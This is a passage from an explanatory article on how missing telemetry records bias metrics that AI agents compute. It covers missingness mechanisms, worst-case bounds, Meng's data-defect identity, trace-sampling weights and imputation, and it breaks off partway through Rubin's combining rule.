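# Missing data in the metrics AI agents compute from incomplete telemetry

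## How events go unrecorded, and the terms for describing it

In statistics, missing data are values that an analyst needs but nobody recorded. For example, a survey respondent may skip the question about income, or a sensor's battery may run flat. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) traces research on how to analyse such data back to the 1930s. The same problem arises wherever a company learns about its software from records that the software sends back. It matters more now that people ask AI agents (language models that can run queries and code) about those records.

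An event is a single occurrence that software could have recorded, such as a session, a call or an error. Telemetry is the event records that software sends automatically to a central store. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies tools for collecting telemetry, defines the word slightly more broadly, as any data that a system emits about its behaviour. A metric is a number computed from event records, such as a count, a rate or an average. OpenTelemetry's *Glossary* uses "event" for the record itself, a log entry with a name and a fixed structure. Using the word for the occurrence is more useful when discussing missing data, because something can happen without leaving a record.

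Suppose a product manager at a company with a photo app asks an agent how long uploads took last week. The agent queries a table of upload records in SQL, the standard language for databases, filtering by date. It averages the rows that come back and reports that uploads took 10 seconds on average. That average covers only the uploads in those rows, and the agent's report usually leaves out the row count and the filter, so the manager can't tell what fraction of last week's uploads it covers. The recorded share is the fraction of the events in scope that reached the data being analysed. If the app made 1,000 uploads and the query returned 600 of them, the recorded share is 60%. The agent can get the 600 by counting rows, but it usually needs another source for the 1,000.

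### Where records get lost

Some records are never sent. When a user or their employer switches telemetry off, the store has no record of that user's later uploads. An app may also crash before it sends the record of what it was doing. Developers also use sampling, which means discarding some records on purpose to reduce the volume of data. For example, the app might send only one upload record in every hundred.

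Software usually holds the records it creates in a buffer, a temporary storage area, before sending them on in batches. *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, a reference page for OpenTelemetry's C++ library, lists a default buffer limit of 2,048 spans, each the record of a single operation. Once the buffer reaches its limit, the library drops spans.

Telemetry often goes next to the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives and forwards it. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* describes how the Collector can lose data. When the destination stops responding, the Collector holds data in a queue in memory, often with room for 1,000 batches, and keeps trying to send it, by default for up to five minutes. After that it drops the oldest data. If the queue fills up first, it drops new data. If the Collector crashes, it loses everything in memory. A queue on disk survives a crash, but data is still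 lost if the disk fills up or fails. Some companies add a separate message queue such as Kafka, which stores messages for another program to read, but only up to a retention limit. A single wrong setting can also stop the flow of data altogether.

These losses are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a queue overflows when traffic is heavy or the network is down, which is also when users' uploads tend to fail.

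A record that reaches the store can still be missing from the metric. Companies delete old records to save money or comply with privacy rules, so a query for the past year may cover only the last ninety days and still return a number. Joins, which combine rows from two tables, can also drop records when an identifier in one table has no match in the other.

### Absent events, empty fields and false zeros

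Sometimes the whole event is missing and the table has no row for it. Other times the row exists but a single field is empty, for instance because the app crashed before it recorded how long an upload took. Survey researchers make the same distinction between unit nonresponse, when a person never answers the survey, and item nonresponse, when a person skips one question. An empty field is much easier to deal with, because the rest of the row still gives the device, the app version and the time, and anyone who looks at the column can find the gap.

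Software can also store an unknown value as zero. Suppose version 3 of the app counts upload retries, version 2 doesn't, and the database column defaults to zero. Every upload from version 2 then appears to have succeeded on the first try, and nothing in the column distinguishes these zeros from true ones. Fan describes the same problem in genetics, where a zero in single-cell measurements of gene activity can mean either that the gene is inactive or that the method failed to detect its activity.

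Ordinary code makes all of this hard to notice. Suppose the store holds these five upload records:

| Upload | Account | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 |
| 2 | B | 6 |
| 3 | C | (empty) |
| 4 | D | 20 |
| 5 | E | (empty) |

SQL databases mark an empty field with a special value, null. According to *Aggregate Functions* in the PostgreSQL manual, the average function uses only non-null values. If five rows contain durations of 4, 6 and 20 seconds and two nulls, it returns 10 seconds. The mean in pandas also skips missing values by default, according to *Working with missing data*. An agent can find the gap by comparing `count(*)`, which returns the number of rows, five, with a count of the duration column, which returns three. An agent that requests only the average gets neither count.

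The manager now wants the average for each subscription plan, and the plans are listed in a separate accounts table. Account D opened this morning, so last night's copy of that table does not include it. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, so it drops account D's upload 4, the slowest on record. The average over the remaining rows is 5 seconds. A left join would have kept upload 4 with a null for its plan, as Prisma, a maker of database tools, explains in its guide to joins.

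An agent can replace the missing values with zero in one line of code, using `fillna(0)` in pandas or `coalesce` in SQL. On the original five rows, this gives an average of 30 divided by 5, or 6 seconds, but two of the five durations are made up. Someone reading the table might notice the error, since no upload takes zero seconds, but someone given only the average can't see the zeros.

Suppose uploads 3 and 5 each ran for 45 seconds before the app crashed. The true average of the five uploads is then 24 seconds. The three answers of 10, 5 and 6 are all far too low, even though the code that produced them ran without an error.

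The tools also treat an hour with no records differently. pandas returns a sum of 0. PostgreSQL returns null for the sum, which its manual describes as unexpected, but 0 for the count. An hour in which the Collector was down can therefore appear on a chart as an hour without errors.

A sixth upload came from a phone whose owner had switched telemetry off. None of these calculations include it, and searching for nulls won't find it, because an event that was never recorded has no row in the table. A table with no nulls can therefore contain only a tenth of the events that occurred.

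### Three missingness mechanisms

The conclusions an analyst can draw from the surviving records depend on why the others are missing. The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which events or values go unrecorded. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore that process, and the usual classification into three mechanisms grew out of this work. Let Y be all the values, recorded or not, and M the pattern of which ones were recorded.

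Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of going unrecorded is unrelated to any data, recorded or not; that is, when P(M | Y) = P(M). If the photo app randomly picks one upload in a hundred and sends only that record, the rest are MCAR. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* classes the data left out of any simple random sample as MCAR, along with data lost by accident when a weighing scale's batteries run out. The assumption is often unrealistic outside deliberate sampling. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper never mentions MCAR, a later term, and instead uses a condition called "observed at random".

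Data are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of going unrecorded depends only on recorded data, that is, P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs), where Y_obs is the recorded part of Y. Despite the name, losses can be much heavier in some groups than in others. Suppose phones deliver telemetry less reliably than desktop computers, and the company's server separately records the device type for every upload. The loss is MAR if, within each device type, records of failed uploads are as likely to reach the store as records of successful ones. If phones make 1,000 uploads, of which 10% fail, the store might receive 20% of the records; if desktops also make 1,000, of which 2% fail, it might receive 80%. The store would then hold 1,000 records with 36 failures, a rate of 3.6%, when the true rate is 6%.

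That example depends on the server's list, because an absent event has no recorded fields of its own. Unless some other source covers the unrecorded uploads as well, there is no observed data that their absence could depend on, and MAR is as strong an assumption as MCAR.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that values go unrecorded depends on those values, even after the analyst accounts for the recorded data. This can happen in telemetry when a dropped connection makes an upload fail and also stops the app from sending the record of the failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 uploads fail, the app loses 40 of those 50 records, and every other record arrives. Even though 96% of uploads are recorded, the store shows a failure rate of about 1% (10 in 960) instead of the true 5%.

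*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines MAR and MNAR relative to a chosen set of variables, so which label applies depends on the analysis as well as the data set. In the phone and desktop example, the same loss becomes MNAR if the agent leaves the device out of the analysis, because failed uploads come mostly from phones and phones lose more records.

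Mathur and colleagues show that adding a variable to an analysis can also introduce bias, even when the variable has no missing values. In a hypothetical example, faulty hardware makes uploads fail and leads people to file support tickets, while strict IT departments switch telemetry off and make their staff file tickets. Faulty hardware and strict departments are unrelated, so the missing telemetry doesn't bias the upload failure rate across all users. But among people who filed tickets, those with telemetry on are less likely to have a strict department, so they are more likely to have filed because of faulty hardware. Their records therefore overstate the failure rate for ticket-filers as a whole.

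The recorded data cannot show which mechanism caused the gaps. Mathur and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, exactly one missing-at-random (MAR) explanation fits any distribution of observed data, so a MAR explanation is always available, whether or not it is true. Support for MAR has to come from knowledge of the causes, such as who switches telemetry off, what the app does when the connection drops, and how long the queue can hold unsent events. Many investigators now simply assume MAR, and Mathur and colleagues want them to argue for it from this kind of knowledge.

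### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Rubin gave different conditions for different kinds of inference. The more lenient one applies to likelihood and Bayesian methods, which fit a probability model with an unknown parameter θ (such as the failure rate) and judge each value of θ by how probable it makes the recorded data. For these methods, MAR is enough if the parameter φ governing the losses is "distinct" from θ, which roughly means that learning one reveals nothing about the other.

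Seaman and colleagues show why in a few lines of algebra. A full analysis multiplies the probability of the data, f(y; θ), by the probability of the pattern of gaps given those data, g(m | y; φ), and sums the product over every value the missing part of y could have taken. Under MAR, g is the same for all those values, so it comes outside the sum as a constant factor. This leaves the sum of f(y; θ) alone, which is what an analyst who ignored how the gaps arose would have used.

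Methods judged by their behaviour over repeated samples, such as the plain average, generally need a stronger condition than MAR. For these methods, Rubin required both MAR and "observed at random", and Seaman and colleagues treat the two together as equivalent to a form of MCAR. An agent that averages the rows it received relies on this stronger condition, whether or not anyone has checked it.

MAR is defined in two ways. Rubin's definition applies only to the pattern of gaps that occurred. Most later writers require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, which Seaman and colleagues call "everywhere MAR". They recount an exchange between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a data set that happened to have no gaps, although its values could have gone missing for reasons connected with the values themselves. Heitjan called the data MAR and Diggle said they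 were not, and each was right by his own definition. The stronger definition is the relevant one for a metric that an agent recomputes every week, because it supports claims about how a method performs over many samples, which is why Mathur and colleagues adopt it.

Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners take the word "ignorable" as "a broad licence to ignore" the missing data. Under MAR, an analyst may skip modelling how the records got lost but still has to use the recorded variables that explain the loss, through weighting, imputation or a fuller model. In the phone and desktop example, an agent that divides 36 failures by 1,000 records ignores the device as well as how the records got lost.

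## Theory: what a small recorded share can establish

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers customer-support questions, and a manager asks how often the agent solves the customer's problem. The company's server counted 10,000 sessions last month, but only 1,200 have an outcome record, because the customer's app must send that record after the session ends and often fails to. The agent succeeded in 1,020 of those 1,200, so the recorded success rate is 85%.

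The recorded share is 12%. In the phone and desktop example, the server's list of device types helped explain which uploads had lost their records. This server kept only a count, so an analyst knows only that the other 8,800 sessions took place.

The true success rate is a weighted sum of the rates among recorded and unrecorded sessions:

true rate = (0.12 × 85%) + (0.88 × u) = 10.2% + 0.88u

Here u is the success rate among the unrecorded sessions. The 1,200 records determine the 10.2% but contain no information about u. An analyst who reports 85% for all 10,000 sessions assumes, often without noticing, that u is also 85%.

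### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed much of the theory of what an analyst can conclude without such an assumption. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he starts from the same weighted sum and lets the unrecorded part take any possible value. If all 8,800 unrecorded sessions failed, the true rate is 10.2%, and if they all succeeded, it is 98.2%. These are the worst-case bounds, and the records are compatible with every rate between them. For any success rate, the distance between the bounds equals the unrecorded share, here 88 percentage points.

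Even so, at least 1,020 sessions succeeded and at least 180 failed, whatever happened in the rest. If the company's contract allows 100 failed sessions a month, the records already prove a breach. They can't prove that most sessions succeeded, because that would take more than 5,000 recorded successes. Recorded counts alone can't establish a majority when less than 50% of sessions are recorded.

Averages are harder to bound than rates. A session can stay open for days, so the unrecorded sessions have no maximum duration and the average has no upper bound. Manski shows that medians and other percentiles can still have bounds when averages do not. If 80% of sessions are recorded, the true median duration must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the recorded durations, but if only 12% are recorded, the recorded durations place no limits on the median.

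Trends have the same problem. Suppose that next month the server again counts 10,000 sessions and 1,200 records, and the recorded success rate rises to 90%. The new bounds are 10.8% and 98.8%, so the change in the true rate could be anything from a fall of 87 percentage points to a rise of 89. A constant bias cancels out of a trend, but the bias changes if a new version of the app sends its records at different times.

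Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that, except in special cases, a single number requires untestable assumptions about the missing data, while bounds can be computed without them. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. An analyst who doesn't want to assume enough to report 85% can report "10.2% to 98.2%" with no assumptions about the missing data, or make weaker assumptions and report a narrower range.

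### Trying other rates for the unrecorded sessions

A sensitivity analysis recomputes the metric under several stated values of u. Customers whose session is going badly may close the app before it sends anything, so the unrecorded sessions could easily have gone worse than the recorded ones. If 60% of the unrecorded sessions succeeded, the true rate is 10.2% + 52.8%, or 63%. If 40% did, it is about 45%. If the recorded sessions are typical, u is 85% and so is the true rate.

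Running the calculation backwards is often more useful. Suppose the company has promised its customers a success rate of 70%. Setting 10.2% + 0.88u equal to 70% gives a u of about 68%. If u is below this tipping point, the overall rate is below 70%.

The manager can now ask whether the unrecorded sessions might have failed 32% of the time, when the recorded ones failed 15%. The calculation doesn't give a probability for this, but an engineer who knows that the app sends no record after a crash may find it quite likely.

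### Why more records do not cure the error

The obvious remedy is to collect more records. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows how much this helps. Let R be 1 for a session with an outcome record and 0 for one without, and let G be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The recorded success rate is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is the recorded share f. Subtracting the true rate, the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). So:

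recorded rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and succeeding, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a true success rate of p. The identity follows from algebra, so it holds however the records were lost, as long as the recorded values are correct.

If the true rate is 63%, the error is 22 points. The square root is √(0.88/0.12), or 2.71, and σ is 0.48, so ρ is about 0.17. This correlation is stronger than it looks because, as Meng points out, a yes-or-no outcome limits how large ρ can be. Here, ρ could not exceed 0.28 even if all 1,200 records came from successes. Under simple random sampling, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), where N is the total number of sessions, so a typical ρ for 10,000 sessions would be about 0.01.

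Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen sessions that would give an equally accurate estimate. It is approximately f/((1 − f)ρ²), which is 4.8 here, so the 1,200 records give an estimate about as accurate as 5 randomly chosen sessions would.

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval does not account for this error. For 1,020 successes in 1,200 records, it gives a range of 83% to 87%. Suppose the company grows a hundredfold and has 120,000 records from a million sessions, with the same success rates as before. The error is still 22 points, but the interval narrows to between 84.8% and 85.2%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

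Raising the recorded share doesn't necessarily reduce the error either. Suppose engineers change how the app sends its records, and this doubles the chance of a record for successes and failures alike. The company now has 2,400 records, of which 2,040 are successes, so the recorded rate is still 85%. In Meng's identity, the larger f reduces the square root, but ρ rises from 0.17 to 0.26, so the error stays the same. The extra records reduce the error only if they include a larger proportion of failures than the old ones did. The worst-case bounds do narrow, from 88 points apart to 76.

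*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests why people trust large data sets so much. A sample of 99% of a population is almost free of error even if its selection is somewhat biased, and people may mistakenly expect nearly the same accuracy from much smaller shares. Still, Meng finds that an administrative data set covering 80% of a population is more accurate than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, unless the administrative data's ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's.

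Nobody can estimate ρ from the records alone, because R is 1 for every record. Meng could calculate ρ for a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election because the election later revealed the true vote. The correlation between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. Researchers later applied Meng's identity to surveys of Covid-19 vaccination.

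Meng suggests using values of ρ from past studies as a guide in similar new studies. A company could do this if it had once found out every outcome for a month, although a change to the app might make the old value useless.

### What the recorded data can test

The counts in the example can't show whether the loss was random. Here are four possible explanations for them:

| True success rate | Chance that a success leaves a record | Chance that a failure leaves a record |
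|---|---|---|
| 85% | 12% | 12% |
| 63% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| 98.2% | 10.4% | 100% |
| 10.2% | 100% | 2.0% |

All four rows give expected counts of 1,020 recorded successes, 180 recorded failures and 8,800 sessions with no record. In the 85% row, the data are missing completely at random (MCAR), and in the other three they are missing not at random (MNAR), but all four fit the data equally well.

*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) calls both MCAR and MAR (missing at random) "impossible to test for". That is true when each observation is either complete or entirely absent, which is the case the paper mainly studies and the case here. The company can test for MCAR once it has some information about every session.

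Suppose the server had also logged the device, and phones made up 40% of all sessions but only 20% of those with an outcome record. Random loss would almost never produce such a large difference. Little's test, which Roderick Little published in 1988, formalizes this comparison. It groups the rows by which fields are missing and checks whether the averages of the recorded fields differ between groups by more than chance would explain. With one extra field, such as device type, it amounts to comparing sessions that have an outcome record with those that don't.

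A large difference is evidence against the data being missing completely at random (MCAR), but the lack of one is only weak evidence for it. If phone and desktop records are lost equally often, but records of failures are lost more often than records of successes, the data can pass the test even though the computed success rate is 22 points too high.

An analyst who has rejected MCAR might next compute the success rate separately for phones and desktops and weight each rate by that device's share of all sessions. The result is correct if the loss is MAR given the device. Without that assumption, the recorded counts for each device fit many different success rates, as they did in the table.

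As Mathur and colleagues note, some MAR explanation always fits the recorded data. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) shows how to build one from any fitted MNAR model. The method keeps the part of the model that describes the recorded values and the pattern of gaps. It replaces the part that predicts the missing values from the recorded ones with the prediction that MAR implies. The probabilities of all possible missing values add up to one under either prediction, so the model fits the recorded data equally well after the change, though its estimate for the whole population can be very different.

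A bad fit can therefore count against a particular MAR model, but not against MAR itself.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. The survey asked people whether they supported independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Not voting counted as a no, so the quantity of interest was the proportion who would turn out and vote yes:

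| Method | Estimated yes share |
|---|---|
| Only people who answered both questions | 92.9% |
| Worst-case bounds | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| MAR model | 89.2% |
| An MNAR model from an earlier analysis | 78.2% |
| Actual result | 88.5% |

The simplest method gave a figure above the upper bound, so it could not have been right for the people surveyed. It left out people who had said no to one question and "don't know" to the other, even though a single no determined how they should be counted. Even bounds too wide to provide a good estimate can therefore show that another estimate is wrong.

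Molenberghs and colleagues see the MAR model's success as support for making MAR the main analysis. The result favours MAR for this survey, but only the plebiscite result revealed which model had come close. A company whose app loses the records of crashed sessions has no particular reason to expect MAR to come as close.

### Limited departures from MCAR

Many researchers consider worst-case bounds useless in practice. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, call them "overly conservative" for most applied problems because they allow for patterns of loss that most researchers would find implausible. The lower bound of 10.2% is reached only if the app recorded every success and just 2% of failures. A manager learns very little about the support agent from a range of 10% to 98%.

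Manski defends such bounds on the grounds that they show the limits of the data and give people who disagree about the assumptions a result they can all accept. This seems right, but if the manager needs a narrower range, someone who knows the app has to rule out the implausible cases.

Kline and Santos propose letting a fraction k of the unrecorded cases differ from the recorded ones in any way, while treating the rest as similar to the recorded ones. The success rate is 85% when k is 0, and the worst-case bounds apply when k is 1. If k is 10%, the true rate lies between 77.5% and 86.3%. The claim that the agent meets its 70% target holds until k reaches about 20%. This is the same tipping point as before, since u is then 80% of 85%, or 68%.

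Kline and Santos tried their method on US wage data in which about a quarter of the weekly earnings figures were missing. The finding that returns to education rose between 1980 and 1990 held up under fairly large departures from MAR, except among the lowest earners. Findings about changes from 1990 to 2000 were much more fragile. They also looked at a 1973 survey for which tax records supplied the missing earnings. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid survey answers, so the data did depart from MAR.

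Another way to limit the departure is to set a minimum and a maximum for the chance that any event leaves a record. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024) show in *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* that their model of limited departures from MCAR is equivalent to setting these limits. One of their examples is an income survey that researchers could compare with social security records. The chance of responding varied with income but stayed between about 60% and 85%.

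For the support agent, suppose every session had between a 5% and a 20% chance of leaving a record, whatever its outcome. The 180 recorded failures then represent between 900 and 3,600 actual failures, so the true success rate is between 64% and 91%. With limits of 10% and 15%, the rate is between 82% and 88%. To show that it meets the 70% target, the company only has to show that at least 6% of failures leave a record. Engineers can investigate that, for example, by making test sessions fail on purpose and counting how many records arrive.

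Recent work shows that the data cannot supply these limits. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, studied confidence intervals that must be valid without any knowledge of how far the loss departs from MCAR. For outcomes with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as success or failure, they worked out the shortest interval that any method can guarantee. When the loss is in fact MCAR and the data set is large, its width is approximately the unrecorded share times the range of the outcome. For the support agent, that is about 88 points, as wide as the worst-case bounds. An analyst who knew that the loss was MCAR could get an interval about 4 points wide from the same 1,200 records.

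Knowing the shape of the data can help in other settings. If the outcome follows a bell curve with a known spread, and every value has some minimum chance of being recorded, missing records cannot completely hide how quickly the curve falls away at its edges. An analyst can use the edges to estimate the centre, and the error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but extremely slowly. Verchand and colleagues show that the number of observations needed grows roughly as e^(1/r²), where r is the acceptable error in standard deviations. Leaving constants aside, reducing the error from a half to a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 160,000 times as many observations. This method does not work for a success rate, which has no such edges, and session durations rarely follow an exact bell curve.

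A company can also investigate some of the unrecorded sessions, as survey researchers do when they follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't respond. Coppock et al. (2017) note that William Cochran's classic 1977 textbook on survey sampling discussed both follow-up samples and worst-case bounds but never mentioned combining them.

Suppose the company picks 200 of the 8,800 unrecorded sessions at random and phones the customers. It reaches 150 of them, and 90 say that the agent solved their problem. The success rate among the 200 is then between 45%, if the agent failed all 50 customers the company couldn't reach, and 70%, if the agent helped all 50. That puts the overall rate between 49.8% and 71.8%. Sampling error adds about six points at either end, which makes the range about 34 points wide, compared with 76 if the company had instead doubled the number of sessions it recorded.

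## Theory: weighting and imputation, and the assumptions they need

Missing records are easiest to correct for when a company discards them on purpose. Large software systems often discard some of their traces because storing every trace is expensive. A trace is the set of spans that one request produces as it passes from program to program. If a company keeps each trace at random with a probability of 1/1,024, each stored trace counts as 1,024 traces, itself and 1,023 that the company discarded.

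Weighting means counting some recorded events more heavily so that they stand in for similar unrecorded ones. When each weight is 1 divided by the known probability of keeping the record, statisticians call the weighted total the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that it works even when records have different probabilities of being kept, as long as the analyst knows them all and none is zero. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling would equal the true total.

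A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose three of the stored traces contain an error. The estimate is 3 × 1,024, or 3,072 errors, and its standard error is √(3 × 1,024 × 1,023), or about 1,770. The usual 95% interval would run from below zero to about 6,500, but a count can't be negative. A method designed for small counts gives a range of roughly 630 to 9,000. To get the standard error down to 10% of the estimate, the company would need about 100 errors in its sample, which corresponds to about 100,000 errors in total.

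If no stored trace contains an error, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, so an agent could report "0 errors" with apparently perfect precision. If N traces had errors, the chance that the sample missed them all is (1 − 1/1,024)^N. This chance falls to 5% when N is about 3,070, so finding no errors in the sample rules out only larger totals with 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that the errors occurred in separate traces. If all three came from the same trace, the company kept or discarded them together, and the standard error rises from 1,770 to about 3,070. *Uncertainty in Aggregate Metrics from Sampled Distributed Traces* (Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely, 2012) takes this into account for Dapper, Google's tracing system. It gives daily estimates of disk activity for two sets of data. One estimate rose about 65-fold in a day and the other about 300-fold.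 Only the 65-fold rise was statistically significant, and the 300-fold rise didn't last.

### Carrying the sampling rate with the record

Companies often keep some kinds of trace at higher rates than others. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) compares the main ways of doing this. In head-based sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives, before anyone knows whether the request will fail. In tail-based sampling, the system collects the whole trace before deciding, which uses more resources but lets it keep the interesting ones.

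Suppose a company uses tail-based sampling to keep every failed trace and 1% of successful ones. Its store holds 500 failures and 1,000 successes. An agent that counts rows will report a failure rate of 33%. Weighting each success by 100 gives an estimated 100,000 successes and a failure rate of about 0.5%.

In Ertl's more flexible method, each program sets a sampling rate for its own spans. All the spans in a trace share one random number between 0 and 1, and a program keeps its span if that number is below its rate. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often program A called program B through a third program, and the three programs' rates are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. All three spans are kept only when the random number is below the lowest rate, 1/8, so the analyst counts each complete chain in the store as eight. The method doesn't allow a rate of zero, because unbiased estimation is impossible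 for spans that a program never samples.

An agent can only apply these weights if it can find the sampling rates. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, describes how to attach the rate to each span. Every trace has a random 56-bit number R. A sampler that keeps traces with probability p calculates a threshold T = (1 − p) × 2^56, keeps the trace if R is at least T, and writes T in a field called `th`. Anyone who reads the span later can then work out its weight, which OpenTelemetry calls the adjusted count:

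adjusted count = 2^56 / (2^56 − T)

The field holds T as a hexadecimal number without its trailing zeros. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives the example `th:c`, which means 25% sampling and a weight of 4. A rate of 1/1,024 would appear as `th:ffc`. If a second sampler discards more spans, it raises the threshold to match. A sampler that doesn't know the overall probability must erase the field, which leaves the span without a defined weight.

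Many stored spans have no `th` value. According to *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*, by the monitoring software vendor Elastic, the major OpenTelemetry libraries only recently gained built-in support for it, and Elastic wrote the code for Java, JavaScript and Python. Without `th`, a company that samples 10% of its traces can underestimate its traffic tenfold.

The field also accounts only for deliberate sampling. If a sampler keeps one trace in 1,024 and an overflowing queue then drops half of those, each surviving span still has an adjusted count of 1,024. The correct weight would be 2,048 if the queue dropped traces at random.

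### Weights when nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody chose the probability that a support session would leave an outcome record, so the company in the earlier example has to estimate it. Suppose its server logged which version of the app each customer was using:

| App version | Sessions | Recorded outcomes | Recorded successes | Recorded success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4,000 | 1,100 | 990 | 90% | 3.6 |
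| Old | 6,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60 |

The recorded success rate of 85% is high because the new version produced 92% of the records but only 40% of the sessions. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group of records to match the group's known size. The old version had 6,000 sessions but only 100 were recorded, so each recorded session stands for 60. Weighting the success rates of the new version (90%) and the old version (30%) by their shares of sessions gives an estimate of (0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 54%, below the 70% that the company promised its customers.

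The standard error is also larger than before:

√(0.4² × 0.9 × 0.1/1,100 + 0.6² × 0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.028

That is 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the unweighted rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 100 records from the old version, so another thousand records from the new version would hardly reduce it.

Apart from this sampling error, the 54% is correct if the data are missing at random (MAR) given the version, meaning that successes and failures on the same version were equally likely to leave a record. The version log doesn't narrow the worst-case bounds, which are still 10.2% and 98.2%.

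Weighting by version changes the estimate only because the version is related to both the success rate and the chance that a record exists. If both versions had succeeded 85% of the time, the weighted estimate would also have been 85%, but with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.

Companies often know the totals for several variables but not for their combinations. Suppose a company knows that 4,000 sessions were on the new version and 4,000 were on phones, but not how many were both. An analyst can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one set of totals at a time. Say the new version's records include 200 from phones and the old version's include 40. After the analyst weights by version, the phone records represent 3,127 sessions, 873 too few. Multiplying the phone weights by 4,000/3,127, and reducing the desktop weights to match, fixes this but leaves the new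 version with 3,787 sessions instead of 4,000. Adjusting for version again brings the phone total to 3,947. The analyst repeats the two steps until both totals are right.

Raking gives the right weights if the chance that a record arrives is a version factor multiplied by a device factor and doesn't otherwise depend on the outcome. If old phones lose far more records than these two factors imply, the estimate can be wrong even when the weighted data match the known totals for both version and device.

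With many variables, or continuous ones such as the time of day, analysts usually fit a model that predicts each session's chance of leaving a record. They then weight each recorded session by 1 divided by its predicted chance. In the two-version example, the model would predict 27.5% for the new version and 1.7% for the old, which gives the same weights as post-stratification. These inverse-probability weights have the same form as Horvitz-Thompson weights, but the probabilities come from a model and will be wrong if the model omits an important variable.

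De Waal and Scholtus make a similar point about calibration, a family of methods, including raking, that adjust weights to match known totals. Statisticians developed calibration to reduce random error in samples drawn with known probabilities, where even a wrong model does little harm. Most users now probably apply it to reduce bias from nonresponse, where the choice of model can be crucial.

### Groups with no records

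If the old version had sent no outcome records, its weight would be undefined (6,000 divided by zero). Even if the new version's success rate were exactly 90%, the overall rate could be anything from 36%, if every session on the old version failed, to 96%, if they all succeeded.

Ordinary code can hide this problem, because a query that groups the outcome records by version returns no row for the old version. If the agent averages over the versions it finds, it will report 90%. If it multiplies each rate by the version's share of sessions and adds the results, it will report 36%, because it has counted the old version's successes as zero. To catch the mistake, the agent has to start from the server's list of versions and look for any that have no outcome records.

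The agent could then report a success rate for the new version only, or give the range of 36% to 96%. It could also assume that the old version performs like a similar version that does have records. This is extrapolation, and whether it is justified does not depend on the size of the sample.

A group with very few records is almost as difficult. If only one of a group's 600 sessions has an outcome record, that record gets a weight of 600, and its outcome moves the overall rate by six points. Analysts sometimes merge small groups or cap large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bring back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

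Inverse-probability weighting relies on a condition called positivity. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns and Machine Learning* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) requires every relevant probability to stay above some minimum greater than zero. Waiting for more data can help if a version rarely sends records, but not if its code never sends them.

### Filling in values

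Imputation replaces missing values with estimates. In single imputation, the analyst fills each gap once and then treats the result as complete data.

For the support agent, an analyst could mark 90% of the unrecorded sessions on the new version as successes, and 30% of those on the old version. The completed table has 10,000 rows and a success rate of 54%, the same as with weighting. But the usual formula for 10,000 observations treats 8,800 guesses as observations, so it gives a standard error of only 0.5 points instead of the correct 2.8. Morvan, Agholme and colleagues (2026) warn in *bigMICE*, a paper about software for large medical registries, that single imputation can make confidence intervals too narrow and produce too many false positives.

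Multiple imputation deals with this by filling in the gaps several times. As Morvan and colleagues describe it, the analyst uses random draws for the missing values to create typically 3 to 10 completed copies of the table, then computes the metric on each copy and combines the results.

The draws have to reflect uncertainty about the success rate as well as about individual sessions. The old version's 100 records are compatible with a true rate of 25% or 35%, so the analyst draws a new plausible rate for each copy before filling in its outcomes. If every copy used exactly 30%, their results would be too similar, and the standard error would be too low, at about 0.7 points.

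Suppose five copies give overall success rates of 51%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 57%. The final estimate is their average, 54%. Rubin's rule gives its variance, which is the square of the standard error:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

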